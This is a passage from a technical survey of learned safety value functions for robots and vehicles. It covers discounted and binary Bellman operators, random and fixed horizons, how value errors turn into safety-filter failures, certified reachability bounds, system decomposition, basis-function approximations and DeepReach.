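El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, drop the shift and accept that positive margins shrink. They develop the theory for reaching a target and note that it carries over to avoiding one. For avoidance with discrete steps, their equation becomes

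V(s) = min( g(s), γ·max over a of V(s′) )

Discounting multiplies each margin by a positive number, so it never changes a margin's sign. On the countdown with γ = 0.9, the state with margin 4 has value −0.9⁵ = −0.59 and the state with margin 13 has value −0.23. Both are correctly negative, although the more distant failure looks milder. The update is also a contraction with factor γ.

Discounting drives the value of any state that is safe forever to 0, provided its margins are bounded. For the parked car, the equation is V = min(5, 0.9V), and its only solution is 0. Starting from 5, the updates give 4.5, then 4.05, and keep shrinking toward 0. Tabbara and colleagues therefore switched discounting off for pure avoidance problems.

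The exact solution still separates the two kinds of state, since doomed states are negative and safe states are zero. But the inequality has to be strict. El-Hajj and colleagues prove the strict version, yet they also describe the set of states that reach the target as those with V ≤ 0, and with an unlimited horizon that rule includes every state. A safety filter that uses these values faces three practical problems:

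- Any threshold above zero rejects everything.
- The values cannot rank safe states, since a car 1 cm from a wall and a car 50 m away both get 0 if they can stay put.
- Small learning errors hide distant failures. With γ = 0.9 and a failure margin of −1, a doomed state 44 steps from failure has a value of about −0.0097, which an estimate with errors of 0.01 cannot distinguish from 0.

Their finite-horizon version avoids the collapse to zero by taking the remaining time as an extra input and starting from V = g when no time is left. With 20 steps left and γ = 0.9, the parked car has a value of 5 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.61, which is positive.

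El-Hajj and colleagues also take the minimum over the whole interval between two decisions, using a finer simulation inside each interval to detect when a car clips an obstacle between two sampling times. The interval's length also affects learning speed, because the discount applies per unit of time. If the discount factor is γ = 0.9, halving the interval changes it to √0.9 ≈ 0.95, so each update removes about half as much error.

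### Learning only safe or unsafe

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep the equation undiscounted and give up the margin instead. Their function b(s, a) is 1 if failure is unavoidable after taking action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. With i(s) = 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it, the equation is

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s))·min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

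An action is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. When each action has only one possible outcome, b is the danger value of a state and action, and is either 0 or 1.

The update is not a contraction, and the equation can have many solutions. Suppose a robot can stand still safely in room A or room B, and a one-way door leads from A to B. One solution labels both rooms safe. Another labels only A safe and counts walking through the door as unsafe. A third labels everything unsafe. No solution labels only B safe, because the robot could go through the door from A to B, which would make A safe too.

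Castellano and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Every solution, except the one that labels all states unsafe, identifies a set of states in which the agent can stay forever without failing and which it cannot enter from outside. A doomed state can never get the label 0, because 0 requires an action that leads to another state labelled 0, and so on without end. In the countdown, the failure at the end forces the label 1 on every earlier state, however long the path is. Any remaining error labels a safe state as unsafe.

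To avoid the solution that labels everything unsafe, the algorithm needs some states and actions that the designer knows to be safe:

1. Train a neural network to label these known cases safe.
2. Collect experience by picking at random among the actions the network labels safe.
3. Compute a label for each recorded step from the right-hand side of the equation, and add the unsafe ones to the training data.
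4. Retrain until the network reproduces all the labels, recompute the labels, and repeat until they stop changing.

Castellano and colleagues tested the binary method on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques. The known safe cases came from a small grid around the upright position. For comparison, they trained a safety critic with the 2019 equation and γ = 0.9999, and picked actions at random from those it scored above a threshold. The binary method had far fewer failures during training over five runs, and its final policy was safe in almost every episode. The discounted critic matched this only at its most cautious thresholds, which allowed fewer actions. According to Castellano and colleagues, there is no simple rule for choosing the threshold for a given γ.

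The theorem's guarantee does not fully extend to the trained network, because it covers functions that satisfy the equation at every state, whereas the algorithm checks only recorded steps. The network can still be wrong between them. The theorem also assumes that each action has a definite outcome and that the list of actions is finite. Because the labels don't measure distance to failure, a near miss gives the learner no sign that failure was close.

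### Looking ahead a random number of steps

All the updates so far look one step ahead. If a robot stumbles now and falls fifty steps later, the bad news has to travel back through fifty estimates. The opposite approach waits for the whole episode and uses its worst margin as the target. That target contains no estimate at all, but it requires complete episodes and varies a lot from one to the next. Chen and colleagues combine the two by looking ahead a random number of steps n:

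V(s₀) = E[ min( g(s₀), g(s₁), …, g(sₙ₋₁), B ) ]

The number of steps equals k with probability (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, so its average is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99. The last term, B, stands for everything after those steps. With probability δⁿ it is the current estimate V(sₙ). Otherwise it is a number larger than any margin, so it drops out of the minimum. The equation has no maximum over actions because it evaluates a fixed policy.

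The update is a contraction because it sometimes leaves out the estimate. Two tables can produce different targets only through B, which uses the table with probability δⁿ. Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the tables by at most the average of δⁿ, which is (1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ). With λ = δ = 0.99 this is about 0.5, so each round is guaranteed to remove about half the gap, compared with 1% for the 2019 equation with γ = 0.99.

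The target is again optimistic, because it ignores any failure after step n whenever B drops out. Chen and colleagues prove that the solution never overstates the danger and that the bias disappears as λ approaches 1, for any δ. On the countdown with λ = δ = 0.99, the doomed state with margin 13 has a value of −0.95, and the sign is first wrong at margin 40. With the 2019 equation and γ = 0.99, the sign is already wrong at margin 13.

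Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In simulation the robot had 37 joints and walked on flat ground, crossed slopes and stairs, or dodged thrown balls. On flat ground the margin combined the height of the robot's body with its tilt, and a tilt of more than 45 degrees counted as failure. They trained a walking policy, then recorded it in 2,048 parallel simulations of 1,000 steps each, with a random disturbance at the start of each episode to provoke falls.

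Chen and colleagues derived the labels from these recordings. They counted a state as doomed if the robot failed later in the same recording, and they set its reference value to the worst margin from that point to the end. If a recording ended safely, they assumed the robot would have stayed safe for ever. "Doomed" therefore means that this policy failed, although a better one might have saved the robot. They acknowledge that the labels can be biased.

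The table gives the percentage of doomed states that each method classified as safe. The supervised network learned the recorded labels directly, so it needed complete episodes.

| Method | Flat ground | Slopes and stairs | Thrown balls | Real robot, pushed | Real robot, thrown balls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 equation, γ raised to 0.99 | 49.3 | 59.7 | 60.5 | 45.2 | 72.2 |
| λ = 0 | 47.4 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 31.8 | 54.0 |
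| λ = 0.5 | 31.9 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 18.8 | 48.4 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 20.3 | 30.5 |
| Supervised | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 19.9 | 23.2 |

On flat ground in simulation, the network trained with the 2019 equation misclassified about half of the doomed states as safe, while the one trained with λ = 0.99 misclassified one in 500. The published tables do not include false-unsafe rates, so the λ = 0.99 network could have achieved this by labelling nearly every state unsafe. That is unlikely, because its values were also much more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.09 compared with 1.04 for the 2019 equation.

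Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to slow one-step updates, and their training schedule supports this. Both methods took their targets from a delayed copy of the network, which moved 5% of the way towards the current network every ten training steps. The copy therefore needed about 200 training steps to reflect most of a change in the current network. Training lasted 2,000 steps, so by this rough estimate, one-step updates could pass information about a fall to states only about ten steps earlier, apart from whatever the network inferred from similar states. Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

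We cannot tell from the row for λ = 0 how much of the gap comes from the discount. The target in that row still leaves out the next estimate 1% of the time, so its average is exactly the 2019 target with γ = 0.99, although Chen and colleagues describe it as the one-step method without discounting. Lowering δ also raised the share of missed doomed states on flat ground. With λ at 0.99, the share was 0.2% for δ = 0.99, 7.8% for δ = 0.9 and 17.5% for δ = 0.5.

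Every method did worse on the real robot, a version with 29 joints. The comparison is also less even, because the λ networks trained on the recorded safe and unsafe labels as well and the baseline did not. That may be why λ = 0 beat the 2019 equation by 13 percentage points when the robot was responding to pushes, after nearly matching it in simulation. In the same test, λ = 0.5 did slightly better than λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that long horizons depend on a predictable future, which was available when a motion-capture system tracked the balls along smooth paths but not when the robot relied on noisy joint sensors. They advise matching the average horizon, 1/(1 − λ), to the usual time between a disturbance and a fall.

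### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

The most direct remedy is to start the exact recursion from V = g, run it for N rounds without a discount, and stop. The result is unique because the starting table and number of rounds are fixed. Failures within N steps count at full weight, and later ones are excluded. On the countdown with N = 10, states up to margin 9 get the correct value of −1, but the state with margin 13 gets 3. The labels are exact if N is large enough that failure from any doomed state must occur within N steps.

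A filter with too short a horizon detects danger too late. It would let the agent step onto the countdown at margin 13. Four steps later, at margin 9, the value drops from 0 to −1, and by then no action helps. Shortening the horizon delays detection further, while lengthening it requires more rounds and, for a learner, labels that depend on events further away.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, faced this trade-off with a simulated four-legged robot. Their safety critic learns from recorded episodes to predict whether the robot will fall within the next H steps. They give failures further ahead less weight in training because those labels are less certain. This makes the cutoff at H steps less abrupt, but it also makes the critic more likely to miss late failures. Longer horizons prevented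 more of the failures that build up over several steps, but they were harder to train, and the critic could become too cautious under unfamiliar conditions.

The next table applies all the equations to the same three states, with γ, λ and δ at 0.99, L at 20 and a fixed horizon of ten steps.

| Equation | Doomed, margin 4 | Doomed, margin 13 | Parked, margin 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact value | −1 | −1 | 5 |
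| Shifted discount (2018) | 0.03 | 1.76 | 5 |
| Present margin mixed in (2019) | −0.85 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Discount inside the minimum | −0.95 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Binary labels | unsafe | unsafe | safe or unsafe |
| Random horizon | −1.00 | −0.95 | 5 |
| Ten-step horizon | −1 | 3 | 5 |

Of the alterations, only discounting inside the minimum and binary labels identify a doomed state however far away the failure is. Both lose information about the parked car. Discounting inside the minimum shrinks its margin to zero, and with binary labels, its label depends on the known safe cases.

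## How an error in the value becomes a constraint violation

A trained network satisfies even the best safety equation only approximately. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore calls the states that a learned value labels safe a candidate safe set, since some of them may still lead to failure. Whether an error causes a failure depends on its sign, location and size. Below, V is the true value of a state and V̂ is the network's approximation of it.

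### A threshold that absorbs the error

Suppose the score is never off by more than ε, and a filter accepts only states with V̂ > ε.

- An accepted state has V ≥ V̂ − ε > 0, so it is safe. The filter accepts no false-safe state.
- A state with V > 2ε has V̂ ≥ V − ε > ε, so the filter accepts it.

The filter can therefore reject a safe state only if its true value is at most 2ε. In *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for the set of states that can reach a target.

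For the braking car, V = d − v²/2, so at speed 2 the car needs 2 units of distance to stop. With ε = 0.5, the filter is certain to accept the car only at distances above 3. Depending on the local error, it rejects distances up to 2.5 if the score is exact, up to 3 if the score is 0.5 too low, and only up to 2 if the score is 0.5 too high. The car may therefore have to keep one extra unit of distance, which is half its stopping distance. The extra unit is the same at every speed, so it matters most to slow cars. It can triple the required distance from 0.5 to 1.5 at speed 1, but only increase that distance from 8 to 9 at speed 4.

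A threshold above zero is needed only because of optimistic errors, where V̂ exceeds V. Without them, a threshold of zero would exclude every doomed state. But ordinary training does not favour pessimistic errors. Jang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that when one network has to cover many arrangements of obstacles, its errors can have either sign, and in rare arrangements it classifies unsafe states as safe without any warning.

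A threshold of ε is often higher than necessary, because it also covers errors too far from the boundary to change a label. The lowest threshold that excludes every doomed state is the highest score of any doomed state. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) corrects learned values by a similar number, which it estimates by sampling. In that paper, a state is doomed if the network's own policy fails from it.

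### From the residual to the error

Measuring ε directly requires the true values. The Bellman residual needs only V̂ and the update T, which stands for one application of the right-hand side of the equation. Let r be the largest residual over all states, and let ‖·‖ denote the largest absolute difference over all states. If T is a contraction with factor γ and V now stands for the solution of the discounted equation, so that V = TV, then

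‖V̂ − V‖ ≤ ‖V̂ − TV̂‖ + ‖TV̂ − TV‖ ≤ r + γ‖V̂ − V‖

Moving the last term to the left gives

‖V̂ − V‖ ≤ r/(1 − γ)

With a residual of 0.01, the error can therefore be as large as 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999. With ε = 10, the braking car at speed 2 would need a distance above 22 before the filter was guaranteed to accept it, even if discounting introduced no bias.

The error in a value function can be much larger than its residual. For ordinary summed rewards, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that if the largest residual is r, the largest error lies between r/(1 + γ) and r/(1 − γ), and that it can reach both limits. At γ = 0.99, a largest residual of 1 is compatible with any largest error from about 0.5 to 100. The residual can be much smaller than the error because errors of the same sign in a state and its successor nearly cancel. If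 every value is 1 too high, the residual is only 0.01. If the errors are +1 and −1 at random, the expected absolute residual is 1, although the values are no less accurate.

The minimum in the safety equation makes this cancellation uneven. For the parked car with margin 5, under the 2019 equation with γ = 0.99, an estimate of 4 updates to 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.01, so an error of 1 leaves a residual of only 0.01. An estimate of 6 updates to 5 because the minimum caps it at the present margin, so the residual is 1. An optimistic error is therefore easy to detect in states where the margin will not fall below its present value.

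The bound also requires a small residual in every state, including those missing from the training data. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if even one relevant transition is missing, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the equation on the rest. In the countdown from the previous section, the margin falls by 1 per step until the agent fails. Suppose the training data contains only the steps from margin 5 to 4 and from 4 to 3, and the network assigns a value of 3 to the state with margin 3. Values of 3.01 at margin 4 and 3.03 at margin 5 then satisfy the 2019 equation exactly on both recorded steps, although the agent eventually fails from all three states.

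This problem occurs on standard benchmarks as well as in toy examples. Fujimoto and colleagues trained value networks on these benchmarks with a million transitions from the policy they were evaluating. Minimising the residual directly gave the lowest residuals but less accurate values than repeatedly fitting the network to targets from an older copy of itself.

A proof that the residual is small throughout a region removes the dependence on samples. Solanki and colleagues wrote a trained value network, with position and velocity as its two state variables, as a formula and used the solver dReal to prove that no state in the region had a residual above 0.1. They used the residual of the continuous-time equation, so dividing its bound by the discount rate bounds the error in the value. The rate was 1 per second, so the error was at most 0.1. The network differed from a separate grid solution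 by only about 0.01, with most of the difference near the curve where the best action switches and at the edge of the region.

This certificate would be useless for a safety filter, though. The true value in their formulation is negative if the agent can reach the target and zero otherwise, so an estimate within 0.1 of it can never exceed 0.1. If the target were a failure set, a filter that accepted only scores above 0.1 would reject every state. The threshold argument is useful only if safe states have true values well above zero, so it doesn't work with any equation that shrinks them all to zero.

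### Discount bias against residual error

Raising γ weakens the residual bound but removes the optimistic bias of the 2019 equation. The table shows both effects for the doomed countdown state with margin 13, whose true safety value is −1. The last column adds the bias and the permitted error to the true value.

| γ | Discount bias | Error permitted by a residual of 0.01 | Highest score allowed by the bound |
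| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7.06 | 0.1 | 6.16 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 10 | 9.10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 100 | 99.01 |

The best choice for this state is close to γ = 0.99. When γ is near 1, the bias is roughly B(1 − γ), with B = 105 here, while the permitted error is r/(1 − γ). Their sum is smallest at 1 − γ = √(r/B), where it equals 2√(rB), so halving it requires a residual four times smaller. The usual practice of raising γ towards 1 during training tightens the guarantee only if the residual falls faster than 1 − γ.

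In the countdown example, the residual can cause a much smaller error than the table allows. Once the agent has failed, the minimum keeps the score at or below −1 + r, and each step back from the failure can add at most another r. The state with margin 13 is 14 steps from failure, so the residual can raise its score by at most 15 × 0.01 = 0.15, whatever the value of γ. At γ = 0.999, its score is therefore at most −0.75, and the filter correctly rejects it. Optimistic errors can approach the general limit only when the failure is much further away, so for failures that come soon, raising γ is a better trade-off than the bound suggests.

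The trade-off is also milder when the agent must reach a target as well as avoid failure. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in this case, if the solution is exact, discounting excludes some usable states but never accepts a state from which the agent can't reach the target safely. Raising γ enlarges the set of accepted states towards the true set.

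Changing the update can also relax the trade-off. The proof above works for any contraction factor, and the random-horizon equation of Chen and colleagues has a factor of about 0.5 when λ = δ = 0.99, so a residual of 0.01 allows an error of at most 0.02. The change makes errors easier to detect but doesn't make the network more accurate. If the network scores the parked car 1 too low, the one-step equation at γ = 0.99 leaves a residual of 0.01, whereas the random-horizon equation leaves one of about 0.5. Computing the longer target requires simulated or recorded futures that average 100 steps.

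### Accepted states without an accepted successor

The threshold guarantees that every accepted state is safe, but the filter may still choose actions that lead from such a state to failure. With exact values this cannot happen, because some action always leads to a state that is at least as safe. Approximation errors can prevent the filter from identifying that action.

Suppose ε = 0.5 and the agent is in a state with a true value of 0.3 and a score of 0.7, which the filter accepts. It has two actions:

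| Action | True value of next state | Score of next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Swerve | −0.3 | 0.1 |

All the errors are 0.4, within the permitted 0.5. Neither next state scores above the threshold, so the filter falls back on the action with the higher score and swerves. The agent can no longer avoid failure, although the filter never accepted a false-safe state. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) stress in *Safe Value Functions* that an agent that leaves the true safe set always fails within finite time. According to Castellano and colleagues, approximations of finite accuracy do not preserve the ability to avoid failure for ever, even with a cautious threshold.

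A condition on the next state restores it. For a threshold c, every state with V̂(s) ≥ c must satisfy two requirements:

- its present margin g(s) is not negative;
- at least one action leads to a next state with V̂(s′) ≥ c.

If the agent starts in an accepted state and always takes such an action, it stays in accepted states and never fails. With disturbances, the action must lead to an accepted state whichever disturbance occurs. Control engineers call a set with this property control invariant.

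The condition does not involve the true value, and accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it. For the braking car, the score d − v² assumes twice the true stopping distance, so at speed 2 it is too low by 2. Yet braking at half strength or more never lowers this score, so the car can stay in the accepted set until it stops. By contrast, a score that equals V at speeds above 1.5 and V − 0.1 at 1.5 or below is never off by more than 0.1 and never too high, but it fails the condition. At speed 2 and distance 2.05 the score is 0.05, so a filter with threshold zero accepts the car. Full braking keeps V at 0.05, but when the speed falls to 1.5, the score drops to −0.05 and the car has no accepted state to move to. The car would still be safe if it kept braking, but the filter's scores no longer establish that.

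Jang and Xiao train for a stronger version of the condition. In the discrete notation used here, it says that a score must never exceed the right-hand side of the exact equation:

V̂(s) ≤ min( g(s), max over a of V̂(s′) )

If this inequality holds everywhere, the agent can stay within the set defined by any threshold of zero or more. Training maximises the volume of states that the network classifies as safe, subject to the continuous-time form of the inequality, and includes a search for counterexamples. The set classified as safe therefore grows towards the true safe set from the inside. On a quadrotor model with ten state variables, the method had much lower collision rates than the baselines.

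### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a filter has a 0.1% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe action at each step, independently of all other steps. The chance of at least one wrong approval in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. Reducing the chance of at least one error over those steps to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

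Independence is a poor assumption for a fixed network, because the network gives the same state the same score on every visit. A robot that repeatedly circles through correctly scored states adds no new risk with each lap. Errors also cluster, because neighbouring states get similar scores. If wrong approvals come in runs of 50 consecutive steps, an average rate of 0.1% means one run per 50,000 steps, and the chance of encountering a run in 1,000 steps is only about 2%. Without any assumption about dependence, if the rate is 0.1% at every step, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 1,000 steps can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

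The filter's error rate can also rise once it is deployed. A policy that earns more reward near the boundary will visit states there more often than they appeared in the data used to measure the rate. Searching over many actions increases the risk further. If a planner tries 20 unsafe actions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is about 2% per step. A planner that chooses the fastest approved action may then choose the one the filter misjudged.

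Value errors accumulate in a similar way even before the filter acts. Computing an undiscounted danger value for N steps takes N successive updates. Each update averages the values of the next states, so it can pass on their errors in full and add its own residual. The final error can be as large as N times the residual. Over 1,000 steps with a residual of 0.001, the error can reach 1, the entire range of a probability.

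Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove the corresponding bound for worst-margin values in continuous time:

error ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ × (time remaining)

Here ε₁ is the largest mismatch at the final time, when the value should equal the margin, and ε₂ is the largest residual of the differential equation. They tested it on a system with position and velocity over one time unit, using a network with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. Their procedure alternated between training and a solver's search for counterexamples:

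1. The solver first certified a total error of at most 0.3.
2. At 0.27 it found a counterexample within 22 seconds.
3. After retraining with 10% of the samples near the counterexample, it certified 0.27.
4. It then certified 0.243, which took about an hour and a half.
5. It found a counterexample at 0.2187, and further training did not bring even the sampled loss below that level.

The function that defined the starting set had a minimum of −0.5, so the best certified error was almost half the magnitude of that minimum. Larger networks might fit better, but they make the solver's formulas harder to check.

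### Loose bounds and errors near the boundary

The bound in CARe assumes that the largest residual occurs at every moment along a path and always pushes the value in the same direction. Real paths usually cross regions with much smaller residuals, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Because the bound depends on the largest residual, one badly fitted region can loosen it for every state, even if the average residual is tiny. Solanki and colleagues responded by adding the largest error in each batch to the training loss, with a weight of 10% at first and 30% during the final phase.

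A uniform bound also gives errors the same weight whether they are right next to the boundary of the safe set or far from it. For example, the braking car at speed 2 is unsafe at distances below 2. Over distances from 0 to 10, one approximation is exact except between 1.8 and 2, where it is too high by 0.2. Another is exact up to distance 4 but too low by 1 beyond it.

| Approximation | Average error | Largest error | Unsafe distances labelled safe |
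| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 too high from 1.8 to 2 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 1 too low beyond 4 | 0.6 | 1 | None |

The second approximation has an average error 150 times as large as the first's, yet with a threshold of zero it labels every state correctly. The first mislabels a tenth of the unsafe distances because its small error lies just inside the boundary.

When the value is a probability, one can bound how much an approximation near the boundary changes it. The function that indicates whether the system ends in a given set jumps between 0 and 1 at the set's edge, which makes the equation hard to solve numerically. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) replaces this function with two smoother ones, one above it and one below, which differ only in a thin tube around the edge. The two resulting probabilities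 differ by at most the largest chance of ending in that tube. If that chance is at most 2% whatever the controller and the disturbance do, the probabilities differ by at most two percentage points.

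## Replacing the grid with basis functions or a neural network

When the dynamics are known, designers can write down the exact safety equation, and the remaining problem is how to store its solution. Representations that use less memory than a grid rely on assumptions about the solution, for example that it can be assembled from the solutions to smaller problems or that a few hundred smooth functions can reproduce it. Neural networks require the fewest assumptions and apply to the most systems, but their errors are the hardest to predict.

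### Splitting a system into smaller ones

Some systems have parts that barely interact. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, give the example of a car that drives at a constant speed v and controls only its turning rate a. Its position (x, y) and heading θ change at these rates:

- x changes at v cos θ
- y changes at v sin θ
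- θ changes at a

Neither x nor y affects how the other changes, so a solver can treat (x, θ) and (y, θ) as two separate systems that share a heading and a steering input. With 100 grid points per variable, the two tables have 20,000 entries in total, instead of the million in a table for the full problem.

The shape of the failure set determines whether the two solutions combine into the right answer. Suppose failure means being inside a rectangular obstacle at one particular moment, so that x and y are both in the obstacle's range. The car is doomed exactly when no steering can get x out of range by then and none can get y out, so the doomed states are those that are doomed in both subsystems. Combining the solutions adds no error to that of the two small grids.

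If failure means leaving a rectangular room, the same steering has to keep both coordinates within bounds. Suppose steering left gives a margin of 2 in x and −1 in y, and steering right gives −1 in x and 2 in y. Each subsystem has a value of 2 because its action is chosen separately. The true value is −1, since either action hits a wall. Combining the subsystems therefore makes a state where failure is unavoidable look safe. This error disappears if the subsystems share no controls.

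A safety value has to cover every moment up to the time horizon, and Chen and colleagues warn that this often rules out combining the subsystems in the same way. A car might be in the obstacle's x range during the second second and in its y range during the fifth, and never touch it. If neither entry is avoidable, both subsystems are marked unsafe, and combining them rejects a safe state. Solving for each moment separately and collecting the states where failure is unavoidable can instead accept an unsafe state. If steering left leads through an obstacle after one second and steering right leads through one after two, the car can avoid a collision at either moment, so this method accepts the state even though no action avoids both collisions. Chen and colleagues prove conditions under which the decomposition still works.

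Disturbances make the approximation more conservative because each subsystem is computed for its own worst-case gust, although the real wind cannot blow in two directions at once. For the rectangular obstacle, this can only make safe states look unsafe. Chen and colleagues describe their results with disturbances as slightly conservative.

### Sums of basis functions

Many systems do not split, but their values may still be smooth enough to write as a weighted sum of simple functions. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, did this for the reach-avoid probability W(s), the highest achievable probability of reaching a target within N steps without first leaving an allowed region. They approximate it by

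Ŵ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_M φ_M(s)

Each φ is a Gaussian bump with a fixed centre and width, so the solver has to find only the M weights. It works backwards from the last step and solves one linear programme for each step k:

minimise the average of Ŵₖ(s), subject to Ŵₖ(s) ≥ E[ Ŵₖ₊₁(s′) ] for every s and a

Inside the target, the next step's value counts as 1. The constraints require Ŵₖ to be at least as high as the estimate for every action, including the best one. So if Ŵₖ₊₁ is an upper bound on the true probability of success everywhere, Ŵₖ is too, and the same holds at each earlier step back to the first.

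An upper bound on the chance of success is a lower bound on the chance of failure, so it can make a state look safer than it is. Suppose the best controller succeeds with probability 0.6 and the bound is 0.93. A filter that requires at least 0.9 accepts the state, although even the best controller fails 40% of the time. The bound can only prove that a state is bad. For example, if the bound is 0.3, no controller can succeed more than 30% of the time.

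The controller derived from such a bound can still be excellent, because it only has to rank the next states that the available actions lead to. If the bound is 0.33 too high in every state, the values of all actions rise by the same amount, and the best one still ranks first. The error does matter when the bound is compared with a safety threshold, because that comparison depends on the bound's actual value.

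There is one constraint for every state and action, which makes infinitely many. Kariotoglou and colleagues sample a finite number of them. To ensure with confidence 1 − β that at most a share ε of all constraints is violated, they need

number of samples ≥ (2/ε)·(M + ln(1/β))

With 500 bumps, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this gives 20,184 samples. The upper bound is no longer certain, however, because up to 5% of the state-action pairs may violate their constraint at each step.

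In the first test problem, a point in a box had to reach a small target around the centre within five steps, despite random noise. Kariotoglou and colleagues simulated the resulting controller 100 times from each of 100 starting states and compared its success rate with the prediction, instead of solving the problem on a grid. The times and memory in the table are for one of the five steps.

| State and action variables | Bumps | Mean gap between predicted and simulated success | Time in seconds | Memory in MB |
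| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100 | 0.07 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 500 | 0.10 | 135 | 80 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.22 | 970 | 320 |

No controller can beat the true optimum, so apart from sampling noise, the true probability is at least the simulated success rate. If the upper bound also holds, the true probability lies between the simulated rate and the prediction, and the gap between them limits the error. This gap is small with four variables, but with eight, the prediction could be too high by 0.22 on average.

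Kariotoglou and colleagues also modelled a miniature race car taking a tight corner around an obstacle, with six state variables and two controls. They used 2,000 bumps and allowed up to 20% of the constraints to be violated. When the car entered the corner at 0.5 m/s, its predicted chance of success was 0.98, and it succeeded in all 100 simulations. At 2 m/s, the prediction was 1, and it succeeded in 99 of 100. The car also took the corner on a real track. These two starting states are an easy test of an upper bound, though, because the bound can hardly be too high when the success rate is near 1.

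### A guaranteed upper bound, compared with gridding

A follow-up by Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2015), *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization*, removed the sampling. It still uses a sum of Gaussian bumps, but the solver now chooses their centres and widths as well as their weights. To show that one sum is above another everywhere in a region, the method compares them bump by bump. If the region has quadratic boundaries, the condition that one Gaussian exceeds another becomes a matrix inequality, which a semidefinite programme (an extension of linear programming to matrices) can enforce for all states at once. The bump-by-bump comparison is stricter than necessary, because a surplus in one bump cannot make up for a shortfall in another, so the bound comes out too high. The published version also requires linear dynamics with Gaussian noise.

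They compared the method with gridding on small problems. A positive number in the last column means that the controller from the bound succeeded more often than the controller from the grid.

| State variables | Action variables | Grid, seconds per step | Bound, seconds per step | Mean excess of the bound over the grid value | Difference in success, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
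| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.34 | +3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 115 | 1.88 | 0.17 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,237 | 1.83 | 0.47 | −8.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 477 | 4.8 | 0.05 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2,926 | 4.15 | 0.19 | +3.1 |

In the third row, the bound overstates the chance of success by 0.47 on average, which makes it useless as a safety threshold, yet its controller succeeds only 9 percentage points less often than the grid's. In the first row, the bound is 0.34 too high and its controller is slightly better than the grid's. The accuracy of the values is evidently a poor predictor of the controller's quality. On the largest problem, the bound was about 700 times faster to compute.

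Kariotoglou and colleagues conclude that their controller does better overall, probably because the grid was coarse. The five differences average slightly below zero, so calling it a draw seems fairer. They are right that the grid was coarse. With three state variables, it had 30 points per variable, spaced about 0.07 apart, while the noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.03. The reference values in the last two rows are therefore also rough.

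The method also ran on randomly generated systems with up to 15 state variables and 5 controls, where computing each step of the bound took about 1.3 seconds. On the largest, its controller succeeded 34 percentage points more often than a standard controller for linear systems. Nobody knows how accurate the values were because no grid can handle 20 variables.

### Training a network on the equation itself

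Basis functions need a designer who knows roughly where to put them. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, let a neural network find the shape of the value function. The network takes the state s and the remaining time τ as inputs and returns V(s, τ), which should satisfy the finite-horizon form of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

min( g(s) − V, max over a of ∇V·f(s, a) − ∂V/∂τ ) = 0, with V = g when τ = 0

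Training needs no examples of correct values. At each step the program picks random states and times, computes the network's slopes by automatic differentiation, and adjusts the network to bring the left-hand side closer to zero. It starts with short remaining times and gradually extends them, because values at longer times depend on those at shorter ones. In the original version, a second penalty pushed the network towards the margin at τ = 0. Later versions set V = g + τ × (network output), so V equals g at τ = 0 whatever the network's output.

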